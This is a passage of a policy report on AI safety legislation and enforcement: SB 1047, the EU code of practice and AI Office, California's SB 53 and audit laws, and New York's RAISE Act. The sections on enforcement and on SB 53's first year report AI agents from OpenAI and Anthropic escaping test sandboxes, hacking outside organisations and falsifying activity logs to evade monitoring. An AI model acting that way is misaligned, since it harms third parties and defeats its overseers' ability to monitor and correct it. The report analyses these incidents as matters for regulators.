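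Several opponents were also new to Sacramento. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Pluribus News reported that the fight had "activated" the venture capital industry. So the bill brought new people and money into AI politics on both sides.

There is little sign that the campaign took people away from technical research. The Action Fund's two highest-paid employees were its executive director and a policy lawyer. Hendrycks is a technical researcher, but the tax return credits him with only five unpaid hours a week at the fund. (Such figures are often nominal, and he may well have worked longer during the campaign.)

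The fund's public tax return does not name its donors, so the source of its money is less clear. Some donors might otherwise have paid for research. The Center for AI Safety, the related research charity, took in $10.2 million in 2024 and had a budget of $7.2 million, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, so donations to the campaign did not leave research short of money, at least at that charity.

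### Did the bill help the field or its opponents?

Many supporters thought the defeat had prepared them for later victories. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep working on AI safety laws (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Astral Codex Ten argued that the bill's supporters had shown they could stand up to large technology companies, and had gained public support and new allies on the left.

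Events the next year partly support this view. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project, and this time they had Anthropic's support from the start of the final debate. The Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The campaign gave organisations experience of getting a bill through the legislature, but so few staff were involved that "trained a policy workforce" somewhat overstates the result.

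Safety advocates may also have learned from their critics. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball advised them to split the bill into smaller parts, such as whistleblower protection and transparency rules. Others proposed allying with unions and AI ethics groups behind one much larger bill. Astral Codex Ten doubted that Ball's plan would work, because companies had ignored the concessions in SB 1047. SB 53, which Newsom signed, was closer to Ball's suggestion.

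Berger was less positive about the 2024 campaign. In a footnote to his March 2025 review of Open Philanthropy's work, he wrote that the original version of the bill seemed to have mobilised "at least some thoughtful and influential opponents" of AI safety regulation. He also thought opposition from open-source advocates had been damaging.

He did not name these opponents, but the timing fits. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024 and then led a new coalition, the American Innovators Network. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that in 2025 the network ran advertisements against a California bill on AI companions for children, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

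But the industry might have organised anyway. In the same 2024 session, nearly 100 companies, including a health insurer and a dating app, opposed a separate bill on discrimination by AI systems. AI companies also had far more money at stake each year. Berger himself said it was hard to know how much of the opposition was inevitable.

The August amendments are a partial test of whether the original bill's strictness was the main problem. After Wiener weakened the bill, Anthropic eased its opposition, but Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not. This suggests that a milder first draft would have won over a few critics without preventing the wider campaign. It doesn't rule out Berger's explanation, because a coalition that has already paid for a campaign may keep going after its first complaint has been met.

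## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act became law. It regulates the companies behind the largest AI models but describes their duties in a few short paragraphs. A code of practice supplies the detail. Thirteen outside experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

The code is hard to place in a comparison of policy and technical work, because AI researchers helped write it and much of it covers how companies should test their models.

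### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations (FLOP) of training compute as the guideline for this category.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the amended law, lists four duties for every provider of such a model:

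- keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros.

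The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. A model trained with less compute can also fall into the category if its impact is equivalent, so the Act partly avoids the weakness that Newsom saw in the California bill.

Providers of models above the threshold have further duties under Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act does not specify what makes an evaluation good or how much risk is acceptable.

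The code fills those gaps. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no legal duties of its own, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show this by "alternative adequate means".

Article 53 gives a presumption of compliance only to companies that follow a harmonised European standard, and companies can rely on the code only until such a standard exists. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

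### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office invited people to take part in July 2024 and held the opening meeting in September. Its first consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Akin's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the code's four working groups. One handled transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with assessing risks, reducing them, and managing them inside companies. Together, those three produced the safety and security chapter.

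Drafts of the code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline and just over three weeks before the duties on providers began to apply.

In the second draft, the chairs mainly added detail and fitted the demands to the size of the provider, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models. It left out key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders a way to measure each commitment, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

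The final safety and security chapter has ten commitments, down from 16, mostly because some were merged. For example, independent outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment but is still required, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

The chapter also gives companies deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for some other harms. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case.

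### The experts and their time

Nine of the 13 experts worked on the safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management.

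Of the nine, only Bengio and Samwald were mainly technical researchers. Three vice-chairs had worked in both technical research and governance: Anka Reuel, lead author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, and Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Including them brings the number of technical researchers to five. Schaake and the remaining vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Marta Ziosi and Daniel Privitera, came from politics or governance research.

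The choice makes almost no difference to the size of the field. If all nine experts had spent half their time on the code for nine months, they would have done about 3.4 person-years of work. At GovAI's 2025 spending of about $300,000 per employee, that would cost roughly $1 million. The experts kept their main jobs, so none of them moved permanently from research to policy.

The wider group of 1,000 participants should be counted with similar caution, because it included AI companies, small businesses and copyright holders as well as safety experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). If each participant had spent ten working days on the code, together they would have done about 45 person-years of work. If one in ten came from the AI safety field, the field would have contributed between four and five of those person-years.

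### Is the chapter technical work?

Sorting the commitments by the expertise they require gives a different answer from sorting the authors by background.

| Commitment in the final chapter | Main expertise |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a safety and security framework | Policy |
| 2. Identify systemic risks | Technical |
| 3. Analyse the risks, including through model evaluations | Technical |
| 4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Both |
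| 5. Reduce risks from the model's behaviour | Technical |
| 6. Protect the model against theft | Technical |
| 7. Report to the AI Office on each model | Both |
| 8. Decide who in the company is responsible for risk | Policy |
| 9. Report serious incidents | Policy |
| 10. Keep records and publish summaries | Policy |

Four commitments are mainly technical, four are mainly policy, and two need both. Between 40% and 60% of the chapter is therefore technical, compared with 22% to 56% of its authors. (The labels are rough, and counting commitments ignores how long each one is.)

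The code was meant to change what companies must do, so writing it counts as policy work even where the subject was machine learning. Companies then need engineers to carry out the commitments, so a European rule can increase the number of technical staff. An Anthropic employee who runs an evaluation for the AI Office does much the same work as one who runs it for the company's own safety team.

The code also creates legal work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the wording of Commitment 8, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. Under Commitment 8, a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking that the arrangement works. The study would have required knowledge of law and risk management,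 but little knowledge of how models work.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are much smaller, and the safety chapter is relevant only to companies with a model that poses systemic risk.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, objecting to the rest and calling the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, although the Act also applies to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI when they offer their models in Europe.

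Google and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier, but they signed the European code. The Act already bound them whether or not they signed, as it still binds Meta, which did not. Their signatures show that they thought signing was the easier way to comply, not necessarily that they supported the rules.

### The AI Office and its safety unit

When the Commission announced the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. In August 2026 the Office had about 145, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Many of them work on subjects such as innovation and research funding, and the Commission formed the Office largely out of an existing directorate, so the number of new jobs in AI safety is much smaller than 145.

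The safety unit, A3, has about a quarter of the Office's staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 people in the unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays a Politico report, says 37, and the researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS about 35. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but these are probably the same people as the A3 staff.

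The unit's growth in 2024 and 2025 is harder to trace. McAleese's census lists 50 people for the whole Office in September 2025. According to tportal, the unit had trouble recruiting and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the AI Office also ran the unit. The experts wrote the whole code during that period.

In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had spent much of his career on telecommunications policy. He entered the field with no direct experience of AI safety.

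A unit of 36 would cost about $6 million a year, assuming $160,000 per person, roughly what the Center for AI Policy needed per person. In 2025 the Commission also sought bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of the main systemic risks. Both sums come from public budgets, so they don't reduce philanthropic grants for research.

The Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Panel members advise the Office alongside their other work, so they should not count as 60 new staff.

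Touzet thought the Office would need more than 150 people to supervise the most powerful models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030 in an open letter. Going from 36 to 160 would add 124 people, more than the 107 that McAleese counted at all the non-technical organisations founded in 2024 and 2025. But low, fixed EU salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for engineers, so money alone may not fill the posts.

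### The groups around the process

European non-profits have also taken on work related to the code, including The Future Society, a policy group; CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety; and SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risk. Their work is much better documented than their growth. If the three had gained 20 employees in total, that would equal about 4% of McAleese's non-technical total.

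Some of their influence comes through official posts, such as that of Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society and is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain asked EU leaders for full enforcement of the code and for more officials able to check companies' claims about training compute and test results.

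The letter is advocacy, but much of the work it calls for is technical. If the campaign succeeds, the jobs it creates for evaluators could be worth many times the small policy effort behind it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself and require changes. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)).

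The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and he had seen the Office's earlier, more cooperative approach first-hand.

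Some requests, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies received questions about copyright and training data because they had neither published the required summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. Most companies in this first round therefore received only questions unrelated to catastrophic risk.

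The Office faced a more serious case in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

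In October the Commission formally asked both companies about the incidents. In November it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An official would need considerable technical knowledge to judge the answers.

In early December, a spokesperson for the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the October requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

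Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some told Punto Informatico that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Did industry weaken the code?

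Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and several colleagues complained in July 2025 that the code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they also objected that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

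Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the members who led Parliament's working group on the Act, disagreed and called the code timely and practical (CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*). CCIA Europe, an industry association, thought the code was still too prescriptive and would burden signatories more than other companies.

Early access to the text would have given providers an advantage, but it does not show what they changed. The removal of the performance indicators is better evidence that the code was weakened, because it made the commitments harder to check. The drop from 16 commitments to ten is poor evidence, since much of the content was kept elsewhere. The companies also failed to get outside evaluations removed, and Meta found the final code demanding enough that it refused to sign it.

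A more serious weakness is that companies still set many of their own standards. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers partly define what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers disclose these choices without dictating them. The three groups behind the November letter similarly complained that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

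The code is arguably the most detailed set of AI safety rules in force. However, companies can decline to sign it, and the binding law behind it is much shorter. A unit of about 36 people also has to supervise companies that know far more about their models than the unit does.

Enforcement could also move away from catastrophic risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because the Act covers many other risks. If the Commission follows her advice, some of the Office's new staff will do work that most people in AI safety would consider outside their field.

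## California's SB 53: the narrower law of 2025

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large AI developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious incidents to the state. The law lets the companies decide how safe a model has to be.

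### The governor's working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academics how the state should govern AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Twenty colleagues from the same three institutions helped them. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version in June.

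Several contributors were also working on the European code of practice. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair for the code, was one of the report's 15 writers, and Yoshua Bengio and GovAI's Markus Anderljung were among the 24 outside reviewers of the draft. If each writer had spent a quarter of their time on the report for nine months, together they would have done about 2.8 person-years of work, slightly less than the similar estimate for the nine European experts. At GovAI's cost per employee, the writers' work would have cost under $1 million.

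The working group took no position on any bill. It wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices, partly because tobacco companies had hidden their own research on cancer. It also favoured protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, a system for reporting incidents, and legal thresholds that officials could revise as the technology changed.

Much of this reached SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written two days before the final vote. For example, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and the bill did so. It was much weaker on outside evaluators, requiring companies to disclose the extent to which they used them but not requiring them to use any.

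### What the law requires

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. A start-up with less revenue would have far fewer duties, even if it trained an equally powerful model.

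A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it responds to incidents. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must comply with them. It can legally lower these standards later, but it must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

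All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, listing basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. Companies already publish much of this in the "system cards" they release with new models, and a system card can serve as the report under the law.

Some dangers can appear before a company releases a model, so large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

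Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

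The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the disclosure rules, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

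### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100M to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500M |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500M | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1B |
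| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; state could sue over harm | No duty of care |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
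| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who manage these risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1M per violation |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Changes to the thresholds | A state agency could change the compute thresholds | A state department advises the legislature |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it |

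SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, as a comparison of their penalties shows. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have led to a penalty of $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Dropping the duty of care still left companies with some legal risk. Transformer pointed out that a published safety plan could help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care in an ordinary lawsuit. A company that ignored its own plan would then find it harder to defend itself.

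### Why it became law

The legislature had been willing to regulate in 2024, too. The Senate gave final approval to SB 1047 that year by 30 votes to 9, and to SB 53 in 2025 by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records. The biggest difference was that Newsom signed only SB 53.

Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and his experts had since written a report that Wiener could build on. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". The governor's office presented the law as good for both public safety and innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

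Wiener made more concessions during the summer of 2025. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, applied its main duties to companies with revenue above $100 million, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and protected contractors who reported dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

The industry was much less hostile than in 2024. In July Wiener wrote to companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to a newsletter from the technology group Project Liberty. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Congress, so it endorsed the bill in September. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Meta called the bill "a step" toward regulation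 that also leaves room for innovation. Dean Ball, who had advised safety advocates to try smaller bills after the veto, called it a "victory for reasonable voices".

OpenAI's position is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the company opposed SB 53. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did argue for a national standard instead of separate state rules, but a company could make that broader argument without campaigning against this bill.

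Trade groups still objected to the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The committee's summary of opponents did not include Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator, the investors who had led the public campaign in 2024, although their coalition was opposing another AI bill.

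Anthropic's support probably made signing easier, because Newsom could point to a leading Californian company that accepted the rules. The changes to the text probably mattered more, since Anthropic's cautious approval of SB 1047 had not stopped him from vetoing it.

### Was it a bigger campaign?

The lobbying records reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) give only yearly totals for each company. Google's lobbying spending in California fell from about $10 million in 2024 to $3.5 million in 2025. OpenAI's rose from nearly $140,000 to just over $155,000, and Anthropic spent more than $200,000 in 2025.

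Google's drop in lobbying spending is poor evidence of a smaller fight over AI, because most of the 2024 money went into the dispute over paying for journalism. Without that money, its spending may not have fallen. The 2025 totals also include campaigns against other AI bills. Miller (2025) reports in *Tech industry successfully blocks ambitious California AI bill* that several of those bills failed, including one on automated decisions.

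The Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was the only new sponsor among the bill's three. Anthropic's lobbying budget, which also covered other subjects, was about 40% of what the fund had paid outside lobbyists in 2024.

The SB 53 campaign would have had 13 full-time staff if all seven people in McAleese's count for Encode had worked only on the bill, along with three people from each of the other two sponsors. That is less than 3% of the non-technical total in the census. The sponsors therefore probably did not need a much larger workforce than in 2024. The senator and two of the organisations had experience from the first attempt, and the new bill contained less for companies to oppose.

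### The first year

It is difficult to tell how well companies are complying. Soon after the bill passed, the Washington lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and so has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

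In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The number of incidents reported in the first year is not public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

The law's best-known test was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, disclosed in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also did not cover the incidents of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems that were disclosed later.

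Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running. That is less certain, because the exclusion is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents also falsified some of their activity logs, which sounds like deception intended to defeat monitoring. A lawyer could argue that this made the attack reportable, but would still have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

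Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because that bill counted a model acting autonomously as an incident. But the event also had to raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. A stronger argument for SB 1047 is that it would have required outside audits, which SB 53 dropped. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed to examine just 18 days and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

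Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". In August OpenAI also asked California for an update, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models getting around a company's internal security.

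Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had already planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

Some of the people working to implement the law come from existing policy groups. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the working group's report, also led *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Five of its 13 authors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen went from Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services, two others joined Coefficient Giving, Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Marta Ziosi moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Ball, who advised them, is now at OpenAI. These moves can give the state or a company an experienced policy specialist without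 adding anyone to the field.

Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents. They also wanted the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### SB 813, AB 1405 and the demand for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected California's standards to conflict with national and international ones, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

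AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. The auditor must also report whether the organisation followed its own safety standards, which outsiders find hard to check under SB 53.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to be audited. But if someone sues a company over harm from its model, a court may take an audit into account, which gives companies a reason to pay for one.

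Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to move faster, publishing the criteria for the higher tier by May 2027 and opening the register that year. Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December. He also told officials to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies, have outsiders check their safety frameworks, require a government-verified "kill switch", and extend incident reporting to loss of control. Several of these ideas resemble parts of SB 1047 that Wiener had given up to get SB 53 signed.

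The demand for auditors depends largely on what California does next. If ten frontier developers each hired five auditors for two months a year, that would create about eight full-time jobs. Placing two verifiers permanently in each company would create 20 jobs, about two thirds of METR's staff count in McAleese's census. The state laws on AI in other areas could create more work, but much of it would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

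Strict independence rules could also make the posts harder to fill. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and a firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. These rules could exclude some of the people who know the models best. Licensed accountants already satisfy some of the requirements, so part of the new work may go to accounting firms, which a census of AI safety organisations would not cover.

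## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating the companies that build the largest AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed a complete rewrite that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has similar rules and adds a yearly outside audit, which no other state requires.

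If a few people can reuse one state's bill in other states, the number of laws could grow much faster than the number of people working on policy.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. Their first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), looked a lot like SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. The draft had the same size threshold for models, a "safety and security protocol", an annual outside audit and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its penalties were half of SB 1047's, at 5% of the developer's training compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

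The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, eleven weeks after Gounardes introduced it. By then the sponsors had dropped the audit and the whistleblower protections, and had replaced the percentage penalties with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The new limits were higher for a developer that had spent $100 million on training, which would have faced at most $5 million under the first draft, but lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million.

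The New York State Senate's final text applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It also counted some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones (distillation). Developers would have had to publish their safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours. The attorney general would have been able to sue developers that broke the rules.

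Gounardes argued in a New York State Senate press release that the bill would leave companies no incentive to cut corners on safety. By June, 12 other senators had joined him as sponsors.

### Hochul's signature and her conditions

The bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December, according to the legislative database Open States. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the technology industry lobbied against the bill in the meantime, and that Hochul proposed changes to scale it back. She eventually agreed to sign the original bill if legislators passed her changes the following year. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* calls the amendments a condition of her approval.

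The text she signed on 19 December was therefore the June bill. It covered the same developers, kept the same safety protocol, 72-hour deadline and penalties, and left the attorney general in charge. News reports made this confusing. Ha, for example, described a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that appears only in the later amendments.

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, so the stricter June version seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

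In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism, because the bill did not say which safeguards were "appropriate" or how much risk was "unreasonable". But the amendments mostly deleted those duties instead of defining them.

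### The rewrite of March 2026

The amendment repeals the original rules and puts a new set in their place. The table compares it with the two earlier texts.

| | First draft, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over $100M spent on training compute | Over $100M spent on training compute | Annual revenue over $500M |
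| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if lives are in imminent danger |
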